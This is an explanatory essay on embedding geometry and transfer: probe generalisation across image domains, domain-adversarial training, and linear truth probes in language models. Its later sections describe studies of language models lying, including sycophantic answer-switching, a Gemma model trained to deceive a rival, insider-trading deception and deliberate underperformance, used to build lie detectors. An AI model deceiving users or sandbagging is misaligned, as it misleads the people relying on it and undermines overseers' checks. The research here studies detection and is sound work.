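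| Sketches | New sketches | 97% | 97% |
| Both | New images of both kinds | 97% | 97% |
| Photographs | Sketches | 52% | 95% |
| Sketches | Photographs | 49% | 93% |

Even the probe trained on both domains does well in the unaligned embedding, because unaligned clusters are usually separable too.

### Cross-condition generalisation

Bernardi and colleagues based their definition of abstract format on a test of this kind, which they call cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP). A condition is one combination of the experiment's variables, such as the class "clock" and the domain "sketch". To measure CCGP, researchers train a linear probe on some conditions, test it on the others, and average the accuracy over every way of dividing them. For photographs and sketches of clocks and butterflies, CCGP is the average of the probe's accuracy when it is trained on photographs and tested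 on sketches, and its accuracy when the two are swapped.

A related measure, the parallelism score, needs no probe. For two classes in two domains, it compares the steps between the cluster centres:

u = mean of clock photographs − mean of butterfly photographs

v = mean of clock sketches − mean of butterfly sketches

parallelism score = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the steps. It is 1 if they are parallel, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Bernardi and colleagues tried every pairing of conditions and kept the highest average cosine, because they did not want to assume which conditions belonged together. In a study of domains, the pairing is already known, and choosing the best one afterwards would inflate the score.

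A high parallelism score does not guarantee transfer, as Bernardi and colleagues point out in their methods. Suppose the butterfly sketches are centred at (0, 0), the clock sketches at (0, 2), the butterfly photographs at (5, 3) and the clock photographs at (5, 5). The steps from butterfly to clock are exactly parallel. But a probe trained on the sketches puts its boundary at a height of 1. All the photographs lie above that, so the probe labels every one a clock and gets half of them right. Its direction still separates the two classes of photograph, but its threshold is too low. Subtracting each domain's average embedding, as for cross-domain agreement, would fix the threshold here.

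The brain recordings show how much separability and CCGP can differ. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four familiar images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images brought a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct responses and the rewards changed for all four images at once, without warning. Bernardi and colleagues call each set of rules a context, so four images in two contexts make eight conditions. To measure the CCGP of context, they trained a probe on three conditions from each context and tested it on the remaining condition from each.

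They recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys, from the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex. Just before the neurons responded to an image, ordinary probes could decode most of the 35 ways to split the conditions into two equal groups. Very few splits had a CCGP above chance. The highest scores were for the context and for whether the previous trial was rewarded.

In the anterior cingulate cortex, a prefrontal area, ordinary probes decoded the context with an accuracy of about 0.9 before the image appeared, and CCGP was about 0.8. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, ordinary probes also reached about 0.9 just after the image appeared, but CCGP was at chance. The two cases would have looked the same from the ordinary accuracies alone.

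An analysis of whether conditions from the same context lay close together in neural activity before the image appeared suggested that context was strongly abstract only in the hippocampus. CCGP and the parallelism score found an abstract format in all three areas, so looking only for clusters would also have been misleading. Parallel steps can support transfer between clusters that are far apart, so missing clusters are poor evidence that a variable lacks an abstract format.

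CCGP for the context also fell when the monkeys made mistakes, by 0.11 in the hippocampus and about 0.07 in each prefrontal area. Ordinary decoding fell by 0.05 to 0.07, which was not significant, but its margins of error were much larger. The contrast Bernardi and colleagues draw between the two measures is therefore weaker than it sounds.

An artificial network that learned a simulated version of the task by trial and error developed a similar geometry in a considerable fraction of training runs. Its last layer represented the context in an abstract format, although neither its inputs nor its outputs explicitly encoded the context. A shared training label can't explain this result, whereas it could explain a similar result for clocks that were all labeled "clock".

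### Which geometry helps a probe

*Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung, 2024) considers inputs that vary in several hidden properties and tasks that each divide the inputs by some combination of those properties. The probe points from the average of the negative examples to the average of the positive ones. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the probe's average error over all such tasks depends on four quantities that can be measured in the embedding, and falls as any of them rises.

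One quantity is how strongly the embedding varies with the hidden properties overall. Another is the effective number of dimensions, which they measure with the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The λᵢ are the variances along the embedding's principal directions. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. The remaining two quantities are signal-signal factorisation, which is high when different properties vary along perpendicular directions with equal variance, and signal-noise factorisation, which is high when irrelevant variation does not lie along those directions.

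More training examples shrink the error from weak correlation or low dimension towards zero, but not the error from poor factorisation. For example, if the difference between photographs and sketches overlapped with the direction from butterflies to clocks, more labelled images would not help this kind of probe.

The formula predicted the errors of probes on small artificial networks and on recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* (John, 2026) reports that the published version of the study also tested the formula on recordings from rats. In those recordings and in artificial networks, representations expanded with experience as the theory predicts, from a compressed code that works well when data are scarce to a richer one. But the theory assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs,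 so although it helps explain why perpendicular class and domain directions are useful, it doesn't predict how well a probe will do in a domain it wasn't trained on.

### Four images and two arrangements

Shen and colleagues calculate when contrastive training leads to transfer in a world with only four images: a clock and a butterfly, each as a sketch and as a photograph. Contrastive training makes two altered copies of an image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. It pulls the copies' embeddings together and pushes the embeddings of randomly paired images apart. Some alterations can make an image's domain or class harder to recognise. A photograph that loses its colour looks more like a sketch, and a small enough crop may not show whether it came from a clock or a butterfly.

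The weight of a pair of images is the probability that altering one original twice produces those two images. Suppose the weights are as follows.

| | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock sketch | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Butterfly sketch | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Clock photo | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Butterfly photo | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

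An image's pairing with itself has a weight of 0.12. Its weight is 0.06 with an image of the other class in the same domain, 0.05 with an image of the same class in the other domain, and 0.02 with an image that differs in both. Alterations would produce these weights if they left class and domain unchanged about 65 per cent of the time, changed only the class 18 per cent of the time, only the domain 15 per cent, and both 2 per cent.

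The training loss in this version of contrastive learning is:

loss = −2 · average of φ(x)·φ(x⁺) + average of (φ(x)·φ(x′))²

φ(x) is the embedding of x, x⁺ is another altered copy of the same original, and x′ is a random image. A few lines of algebra show that the loss is smallest when the dot product of any two embeddings is as close as possible to 16 times the weight of the pair. Four numbers per embedding would allow an exact match. Shen and colleagues allow only three, so the embedding loses some of the structure, and the eigenvalues of the table determine which part.

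An eigenvector of the table is a pattern of values over the four images that changes only in scale when multiplied by the table. The eigenvalue is the factor by which it scales. This table has four such patterns, each made of 1s and −1s. The class pattern, for example, gives 1 to both clocks and −1 to both butterflies. Multiplying it by the first row gives 0.12 − 0.06 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.09. The other clock row also gives 0.09, and both butterfly rows give −0.09.

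| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Eigenvalue | After swapping 0.05 and 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Class | + | − | + | − | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Crossed | + | − | − | + | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The best three-number embedding keeps the patterns with the three largest eigenvalues and drops the crossed pattern. Each coordinate is the pattern's sign times 2√λ, where λ is the eigenvalue, so the coordinates have sizes 1.00, 0.66 and 0.60. All four images have the same first coordinate, so only the domain and class coordinates distinguish them.

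Now suppose altered photographs of clocks resemble sketched butterflies more often than sketched clocks, which swaps 0.05 and 0.02 throughout the table. The class pattern's eigenvalue drops to 0.03, and the crossed pattern takes its place.

| Image | Original weights | Swapped weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clock sketch | (0.66, 0.60) | (0.66, 0.60) |
| Butterfly sketch | (0.66, −0.60) | (0.66, −0.60) |
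| Clock photo | (−0.66, 0.60) | (−0.66, −0.60) |
| Butterfly photo | (−0.66, −0.60) | (−0.66, 0.60) |

In both cases, a classifier trained on the sketches labels an image a clock if its second coordinate is positive. It classifies both photographs correctly with the original weights and incorrectly with the swapped weights, so its error on photographs rises from 0 to 100 per cent.

The four points occupy the same four corners in both cases, so a plot would look identical if it were unlabelled or coloured only by domain. The number of clusters, the distances between them and the silhouette score of the four groups are also the same. Colouring by class would reveal the swap here because the embedding is effectively two-dimensional, but it would not be reliable on a UMAP or t-SNE map of a larger embedding. The parallelism score distinguishes the cases, since it is 1 with the original weights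 and −1 after the swap.

Shen and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of classes, with many images in each class-domain pair and links drawn at random according to the weights. They assume that the weight is largest between an image and itself (or, in the larger model, between images of the same class and domain) and smallest between images that differ in both class and domain. A linear classifier trained on one domain then has a low error on the other, even though the domains remain separate enough in the embedding for another linear classifier to identify them with a low error.

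### A weaker condition for transfer

HaoChen and colleagues show that transfer needs less than this. They require only that more of the links between domains connect images of the same class than images of different classes. An earlier analysis by Cai and colleagues required links within a class to be stronger than links within a domain. The original weights above don't meet that condition (0.05 against 0.06), but the classifier still transfers perfectly.

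HaoChen and colleagues' weaker condition also explains why transfer can work both when the classes are clocks and butterflies and the domains are photographs and sketches, and when these roles are swapped. The earlier condition requires links within a class to outweigh links within a domain. Swapping classes and domains reverses that comparison, so the earlier condition can hold for at most one of the two transfers.

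HaoChen and colleagues' theorem requires only a small amount of linking between domains. Suppose that every image has at most 1 per cent of its link weight outside its own class-domain pair. With the example constant they give, the theorem applies if every photographed clock has at least 0.08 per cent of its link weight with sketched clocks, and if such links are at least eight times as strong as links between different classes in different domains. The guaranteed error is small only when the links are well above that minimum.

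The four-image world can show why the comparison across domains is enough. Let the weights be 0.12 for an image with itself, 0.06 for the same class in the other domain, 0.02 for the other class in the same domain and 0.05 for images that differ in both. Shen and colleagues' condition fails, because 0.02 is smaller than 0.05. The eigenvalues of the class, crossed and domain patterns are now 0.11, 0.09 and 0.03, so the embedding keeps the class and crossed patterns:

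| Image | Class coordinate | Crossed coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Clock sketch | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Butterfly sketch | −0.66 | −0.60 |
| Clock photo | 0.66 | −0.60 |
| Butterfly photo | −0.66 | 0.60 |

A classifier trained on the sketches scores each image by its dot product with the clock sketch. The clock photograph scores 0.44 − 0.36 = 0.08 and the butterfly photograph scores −0.08, so both fall on the correct side of the boundary. The parallelism score is only 0.1 because the steps in the two domains are almost perpendicular. Transfer can therefore be perfect despite a low parallelism score if the clusters are tight enough. But the photographs are only a tenth as far from the boundary as the sketches, so a little variation within each cluster would cause errors.

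### What happened with real images

Shen and colleagues tested these ideas on 40 classes and four domains from DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles. They compared contrastive training on unlabelled images from both the source and target domains with Ganin and colleagues' domain-adversarial training. To measure how separate the domains were, they trained classifiers to tell which domain altered images of the same class came from.

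| DomainNet, average over 12 transfers | Contrastive | Domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Error in telling domains apart within a class | 7.5% | 13.6% |
| Error in telling classes apart within a domain | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy in the target domain | 44.9% | 45.8% |

In the contrastive embedding, the domains were about as easy to tell apart as the classes. Contrastive training and the adversarial method were almost equally accurate on DomainNet. On Living-17, a collection of animal photographs in which the two domains contain different kinds of animal within each class, contrastive training was more accurate, at 75.1 per cent against 71.3 per cent.

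Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on labelled source images before testing it, which may have changed the embedding, so these accuracies are not pure probe results. A network they trained only on the labelled source images, with the same strong alterations, reached 37.7 per cent on DomainNet. Most of the transfer therefore did not require unlabelled images from the target domain, and contrastive training added about seven points.

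Shen and colleagues used linear classifiers on the contrastive embeddings to check whether class and domain lay along different directions. Class and domain directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine below 0.02. The cosine between directions for the same class in different domains averaged 0.40 on Living-17 and 0.19 (about 79 degrees) on DomainNet. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in magnitude, so the class directions were related but far from parallel.

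How much of that angle reflects a real difference between domains is unclear. Two classifiers trained on separate halves of the photographs would also differ in their weights, so the cosine between them would be a better benchmark than 1. Even if the whole angle reflects a difference between domains, the measurements are consistent with a partly aligned embedding, in which some of what distinguishes a clock is shared across domains and some is specific to one.

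There is also evidence that links between domains matter. Shen and colleagues estimated the weight for each pair of groups from how often a classifier confused the two. The ratios of these estimates accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in relative accuracy across 12 transfers. That is a good fit, though they tuned two parameters on only 12 points.

A more convincing test limited the training data to images whose domain a classifier could most easily identify, removing those most likely to connect the domains. Accuracy in the target domain was 4 to 16 percentage points lower than with random training subsets of the same size.

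### Training a network to hide the domain

Domain-adversarial training takes the opposite approach and tries to hide the domain. Ganin and colleagues use class labels only for the source images, but domain labels for all of them. For the layers that produce the embedding, the training loss is:

loss = error in predicting the class − strength × error in guessing the domain

The minus sign comes from a "gradient reversal" layer in front of the domain classifier, the part of the network that predicts the domain. The layer passes the embedding forward unchanged. During training, it multiplies the corrections sent back to the earlier layers by a negative number, so those layers change in ways that make the domain harder to predict.

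Ganin and colleagues found that the points for source and target images overlapped much more in t-SNE plots after adversarial training. They report a strong correspondence between this overlap and accuracy in the target domain. With plain handwritten digits as the source and digits over patches of colour photographs as the target, adversarial training raised accuracy from 52 to 77 per cent. A network trained with target labels reached 96 per cent.

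Both colours appear throughout the same regions of the plots, which supports the claim that the training mixed the domains. But the colours mark only the domain, so the plots don't show that the classes match. The domains could look just as well mixed if a class from one overlapped a different class from the other. The accuracy figures, independently of the plots, make such a swap unlikely in that experiment.

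Another experiment by Ganin and colleagues shows how loosely mixing and transfer can be connected. They classified Amazon reviews as favourable or unfavourable, with books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances as the domains. They measured how far apart two domains were with a proxy distance based on a classifier's error ε in telling them apart:

distance = 2(1 − 2ε)

The distance ranges from 0, when the error is 50 per cent, to 2, when the error is 0. By this formula, the DomainNet errors of 7.5 and 13.6 per cent give distances of 1.70 and 1.46, so even the adversarial embedding was far from invariant.

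On the reviews, adversarial training reduced the distance, but average accuracy over the 12 transfers rose only from 76.1 to 76.3 per cent. An older method by Chen and colleagues, which learns to reconstruct reviews from corrupted copies, increased the distance compared with the raw data, but an ordinary network using its features averaged 80.3 per cent. This does not strictly contradict the theory behind adversarial training, although Ganin and colleagues remark that it seems to. Ben-David and colleagues' inequality only sets an upper limit on the target error, and a large distance makes that limit uninformative. Adding adversarial training to the older method's features raised the average to 81.3 per cent, so reducing the distance still helped a little.

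### Why mixing the domains is not enough

Domains can be indistinguishable in an embedding that is useless for classification. In the simplest case Zhao and colleagues describe, a network gives every input the same embedding, so the classes are indistinguishable too. Training on labelled source images prevents this. Their example with points on a line matters more because transfer fails even though the source classes remain perfectly separable.

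They derive a condition that does guarantee transfer:

target error ≤ source error + distance between the domains + disagreement between the labelling rules

The last term is the share of embeddings on which the two domains' ideal classifiers disagree. Zhao and colleagues note that it amounts to the error of one domain's ideal classifier on the other domain. Estimating this term requires some labels from both domains, so measuring how well unlabelled points mix is not enough. A transfer test uses such labels.

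Different class proportions also limit how accurate a classifier can be across both domains. Suppose clocks make up 70 per cent of the sketches and 30 per cent of the photographs, and the embedding hides the domain perfectly. Any classifier must then label the same share of images as clocks in both domains. If that share is 70 per cent, it mislabels at least 40 per cent of the photographs. If it is 50 per cent, it mislabels at least 20 per cent of the images in each domain. Whatever the share, the two error rates add up to at least 40 per cent. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general limit that also covers embeddings that hide the domain only partly. In this example, their minimum for the sum is much lower, about 6 per cent.

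Their experiments with three collections of digits fit this argument. Under adversarial training, accuracy in the target domain rose quickly and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source images kept improving. They attribute the decline to forcing the domains together when the digits occur in different proportions in each. Ganin and colleagues saw a similar decline on photographs of office objects, but the decline was far worse when they switched the domain classifier off. A decline therefore doesn't by itself show that invariance caused it, and the proof about class proportions is stronger evidence than the accuracy curves.

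*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) adds that the usual training objectives do not measure the information lost when an embedding is made invariant. One proposed remedy matches the domains separately within each class, so that sketched clocks must match photographed clocks. *Invariant Risk Minimization* shows that this can still miss a classifier that would work in both domains. Matching within classes also requires labels for the target domain, or guesses at them, and wrong guesses could produce the swapped arrangement.

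Merged domains are thus neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. Classifiers trained on the contrastive embeddings transferred even though the domains were clearly separate, and transfer fails in Zhao and colleagues' example despite perfectly mixed domains. A classifier can therefore succeed or fail in a new domain whether a plot shows photographs and sketches overlapping or in separate groups.

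### Interpreting a transfer score

A transfer score depends on the classifier as well as the embedding. HaoChen and colleagues trained three linear classifiers on the source domain of Living-17, using the same embeddings for each. Logistic regression, the usual choice, classified 54.7 per cent of the target images correctly. A classifier that used the average embedding of each class as its weights got 67.4 per cent right. Giving more weight to the directions in which the embeddings varied most raised its accuracy to 72.0 per cent.

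The embeddings were the same each time, so the 17-point difference came entirely from the probe. The averaging classifier was less accurate than logistic regression on the source domain but more accurate on the target, so a researcher who picked the probe by its source accuracy would have underestimated the transfer. Picking it by its target accuracy would also be a mistake, because that uses the target labels, which should be held out. Choosing the probe in advance or reporting results for several is better.

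When there are few classes, chance can also produce high scores. Suppose four tight clusters lie at random in a high-dimensional space. A probe trained on the two photograph clusters will put both sketch clusters on the correct sides about one time in five, and score 100 per cent. About as often, it will put both on the wrong sides and score 0. The average is 50 per cent, but a single result is weak evidence. For this reason, Bernardi and colleagues compared CCGP with the whole range of scores from randomly placed conditions. With ten or more classes, a researcher can instead rename whole classes in one domain, as in the shuffle test for cross-domain agreement.

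A probe can transfer well because of a simple cue that both domains share. If the clocks are round in both photographs and sketches, a probe that detects roundness will transfer well, but it will also misclassify dinner plates as clocks. Testing the probe on plates and square clocks would show whether it relies on roundness. The raw-image and untrained-network baselines for cross-domain agreement are also useful here.

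Failure is harder to interpret than success, because a probe can fail on the sketches even if the embedding contains a direction that separates butterflies from clocks in both domains. For example, if most of the photographed butterflies sit on green leaves, the probe may rely on green instead. Averaging over several sets of photographs, or balancing the backgrounds, would make the probe more likely to find the shared direction. A probe can also find the right direction but fail because its threshold is wrong for the sketches, as in the example with parallel steps.

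Transfer can also work in one direction and fail in the other. In Ganin and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on photographs of house numbers classified 55 per cent of handwritten digits correctly without any adaptation. A network trained on the handwritten digits classified only about 25 per cent of the house numbers correctly, and adversarial training did not improve this. Ganin and colleagues suggest that the house numbers are more varied, so training on them produces more general features. Reporting only one direction would have given a misleading answer about whether the domains correspond.

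When transfer fails, a probe trained on labelled images from both domains can narrow down the reason. If this probe also fails on new images despite plenty of training data, probably no single linear boundary separates the classes in both domains. If it succeeds, such a boundary exists, but one would usually exist even if the clusters were not aligned across domains. The number of labelled sketches the probe needs is more informative. If adding a few sketches to the photographs brings the probe close to the accuracy it reaches with many, the two domains probably share most of the class direction. If it needs as many sketches as a probe trained on sketches alone, the photographs did not help.

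## Whether language models have one direction for truth or several

The same problem arises in language models, where the classes are true and false statements and the domains are the subjects, sentence forms and kinds of lying in which they appear. If a model has a single direction for truth, a probe trained on statements about cities should also work on arithmetic, on sentences containing "not" and on a chatbot's lies. Researchers hope to build lie detectors from such probes, so they need to know which domains a probe fails to transfer to.

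### The first maps, and the trouble with "not"

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave Meta's LLaMA-2 models sets of simple statements, for example that a city is in a certain country or that a Spanish word has a certain English meaning. They took the embedding at the end of each statement and mapped these embeddings with PCA. In the two larger models, true and false statements separated clearly within each set. The direction of separation was often, but not always, the same across sets. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model.

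Probes trained on both kinds of number comparison labelled 97 per cent of the Spanish translations correctly. To check whether wording alone could explain this, *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) trained classifiers on the letters and words of the statements, without any embeddings. These classifiers scored 49 per cent on the translations, which is chance. The transfer from numbers to Spanish vocabulary therefore depends on something the model computes.

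Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) raised the main objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Their probes, trained on other subjects, labelled 81 to 83 per cent of scientific facts correctly but only 37 to 41 per cent of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60 per cent. They concluded that the probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in general.

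### Scores below chance

An accuracy of 37 per cent suggests that the probe has found something, because a probe that had found nothing would be right about half the time. Later studies mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which makes such cases easier to recognise. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6 and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly placed threshold cannot lower it.

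An AUROC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance. An AUROC of 0 means every false statement ranks above every true one. The embedding still separates the two classes along the probe's direction, so reversing the probe's sign would make the ranking perfect, but nobody could know to reverse it without some labels from the new domain.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found an almost complete reversal of this kind. They tested four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and trained a separate probe at every layer. Six of their nine tasks concern cities: simple facts, negated facts, pairs of facts joined by "and", and three that involve counting how many cities on a list are in a given country. The other three are arithmetic problems with one, two or three operations.

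In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on simple facts are nearly perfect on new simple facts from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated facts is close to 0, meaning they almost always score false negated statements above true ones. This reversal disappears in the middle layers, where the probes work on both kinds of statement. The layer a study examines can therefore determine whether it finds opposite truth directions for the two sentence forms, as at layer 7, or a common one, as at later layers.

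Two features are enough to produce this pattern. One is truth, and the other is whether the city and country belong together.

| Statement | True | City and country belong together |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | + | + |
| Paris is in Australia | − | − |
| Paris is not in Australia | + | − |
| Paris is not in France | − | + |

The features agree in the first two rows and disagree in the last two, like the class and crossed patterns in the four-image example. Suppose the embedding represents truth with strength τ and association with strength α, along perpendicular directions. A probe that points from the average false statement to the average true one, using only sentences without "not", weights the features by τ and α. On negated sentences, it gives:

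score of a true statement = τ² − α²

score of a false statement = α² − τ²

The ranking is backwards when association is stronger than truth, and correct otherwise. Training the probe on equal numbers of both sentence forms averages out association and leaves only truth. Marks and Tegmark gave a similar explanation for the opposite directions on their maps, and found that training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer.

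The measurements fit this account. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed that truth occupies a plane containing two directions, a general one that marks truth the same way in affirmative and negated sentences and one that reverses under negation. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation related to truth lies along each. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounts for about 38 per cent and the general one for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounts for about 33 per cent. By layer 16, the general direction accounts for more than the reversing one. The plane therefore seems to describe one stage of the computation rather than an arrangement that holds across layers.

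How well a truth probe transfers depends on the model's capability as well as the layer's depth. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. Transfer failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success and probed only one layer of each model. In Llama-3.1-8B, that layer was close to the one where the general and reversing directions are equally strong, so some of its failures may come from the choice of layer.

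A classifier's answers can reverse without any concept of truth. Garg's wording-only classifier, trained on "larger than" statements, got every "smaller than" statement wrong. A large first number makes a "larger than" statement likely to be true and a "smaller than" statement likely to be false. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model's embeddings was right only 7 per cent of the time, so it may have relied on the same cue.

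A truth probe's predictions can reverse on new data even when the truth is still recoverable from the model's embeddings. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used rewards to train a Gemma model to report a secret 0 or 1 truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A truth probe trained on conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival. The true number and the number the model should report are always the same with the ally, so the training labels could not distinguish them. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same embeddings. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt states the number outright, so the result concerns what a probe can recover, not what the model believes.

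Truth probes generalize more easily across negation than across counting. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on counting statements about two cities scored 0.57 on statements about five, while a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. The drop began at three cities, where the model can no longer answer by checking whether both cities are in the country. The harder statements are also longer, so length may explain part of the drop.

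Even the prompt can change the truth direction. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact and "Answer:" after it made the direction almost perpendicular to the one found without them. The added text also improved transfer from two-operation sums to the simple, negated and paired facts, to an average of 0.96.

### Truth at several levels of generality

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that a model has many truth directions, some of which work in every domain, some in a few and some in only one. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five types of truth:

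- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical (facts about the world)
- logical (valid inferences)
- fictional (facts within a story)
- ethical (whether an action is wrong)

They added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a science question, then asked it again on behalf of a supposed expert who favoured a different answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the expert's answer. In the "expectation-inverted" set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie. They also used existing tests of lying in role play, insider trading and deliberate underperformance.

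Every probe scored above 0.95 in its own domain. Probes trained on one of the five types of truth also worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five types, well below chance. Yet one probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe.

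The labels partly explain the 0.28. A true statement is labeled honest in the ordinary sets and a lie in the inverted one, so a perfect detector of factual truth would have an AUROC of 0 on the inverted set. The joint probe must therefore use something besides whether the statement is factually correct.

Two domains can have something in common even when transfer between them fails, because a strong cue specific to one domain can outweigh a weaker shared one, as green leaves could in the photographs of butterflies. Suppose the step from false to true in each domain has a shared part, which accounts for a tenth of the step's squared length, and a part specific to that domain, which is perpendicular to the shared part and to the other domains' specific parts. The steps in any two domains then have a cosine of 0.1, and a little variation within the classes would bring transfer accuracy close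 to chance.

Averaging the steps from many domains brings out the shared part, because the shared parts all point the same way, unlike the private ones. A single domain's step has a cosine of 0.32 with the shared direction, while the average over 20 domains has a cosine of 0.83. This fits a result from Liu and colleagues (2024), recounted by Ying and colleagues, that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25 per cent of their accuracy on new ones, while probes trained on more than 40 transferred robustly. In such a model, truth directions are partly shared and partly separate, and the proportion can differ for every pair of domains.

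There is also reason to expect some sharing. When true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones, tracking whether the text so far is accurate helps a model predict what comes next. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer network on text with this pattern. The network first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true statements from false ones along a line.

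### Comparing two probes by their scores

An ordinary cosine compares two probes weight by weight, and it can be badly misleading when the embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Ying and colleagues use the Mahalanobis cosine instead. For probes with weights a and b, it is:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test embeddings, which records how much they vary in each direction and which of their numbers vary together. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test statements, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations, so the expression is the correlation between the two sets of scores.

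In an embedding of two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 100 and 1, probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests they are nearly opposite. Their Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each number by its variance, is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The probes' weights differ only on the second number, which varies much less than the first, so the probes rank most statements in a similar order.

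Llama-3.3-70B's embeddings have 8,192 numbers, but Ying and colleagues estimate that the data effectively vary in fewer than 100 directions. The Mahalanobis cosine explained 98 per cent of the variation in transfer across pairs of domains (R² = 0.98), compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. Probes for definitional truth reached 0.99 on empirical truth, although the ordinary cosine between the two directions was near zero.

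The 0.98 is less surprising than it looks because one of the two probes in each comparison was trained on the test domain and almost always classifies it correctly. Correlating with that probe's scores is therefore nearly the same as correlating with the labels. The measure explains transfer well, but it cannot predict transfer to a domain that has no labels.

Low cosines between truth directions are weaker evidence for separate directions than commonly argued, because they are compatible with both good transfer and reversed transfer. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares directions for correct answers on three question sets in five models and finds no ordinary cosine above 0.31. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a case of reversed transfer, in which a probe trained on common misconceptions scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on a test of made-up answers, while a probe trained on that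 test's own data reached 0.99. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.08 in magnitude. The same caution applies to the angles that Shen and colleagues measured between class directions for photographs and sketches.

### Erasing directions one at a time

Concept erasure tests whether domains share a direction by removing it and looking at what still works. The simplest form starts with a probe whose direction w has length 1 and changes every embedding x to:

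x′ = x − (x · w) w

All the new embeddings have the value 0 along w, so no later probe can use that direction. If a new probe still succeeds, the embeddings also hold the information in other directions. Repeatedly training a probe and removing its direction gives a series of perpendicular directions.

Ying and colleagues first trained probes on all the domains together. The first direction they found had accuracies from 0.85 on logical truth to 1.00 on insider trading, and the next four also worked across domains. After removing these and other directions common to several domains, they trained probes on one domain at a time. Most of the directions these probes found worked well in their own domain but were near chance in the others. A standard probe would not have revealed these directions, because it mixes domain-specific and shared signals.

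A second method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), removes everything a linear probe could use to predict a chosen label while changing the embeddings as little as possible. After Ying and colleagues erased one type of truth, probes for that type fell to chance. Probes for the other types remained perfect in their own domains but now transferred to only some of the others. These results fit neither a single truth direction, since erasing it would have ruined every probe, nor a separate direction for each type, since erasing one would have left transfer among the rest intact. When the researchers fitted a model of overlapping directions to the results, directions shared by three to six domains received the most weight.

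### Whether a joint probe only adds up separate signals

A joint probe can succeed even if the domains share no direction for truth. If truth about cities varied only along the first axis of an embedding and truth about arithmetic only along the second, a probe trained on either subject would be at chance on the other, but a probe with weights (1, 1) would classify both correctly. The joint probe of Ying and colleagues was trained on examples from every domain in which it succeeded, so its success alone can't rule out separate directions. Finding five perpendicular joint directions can't rule them out either, since each domain might have several signals of its own that the joint probes combine.

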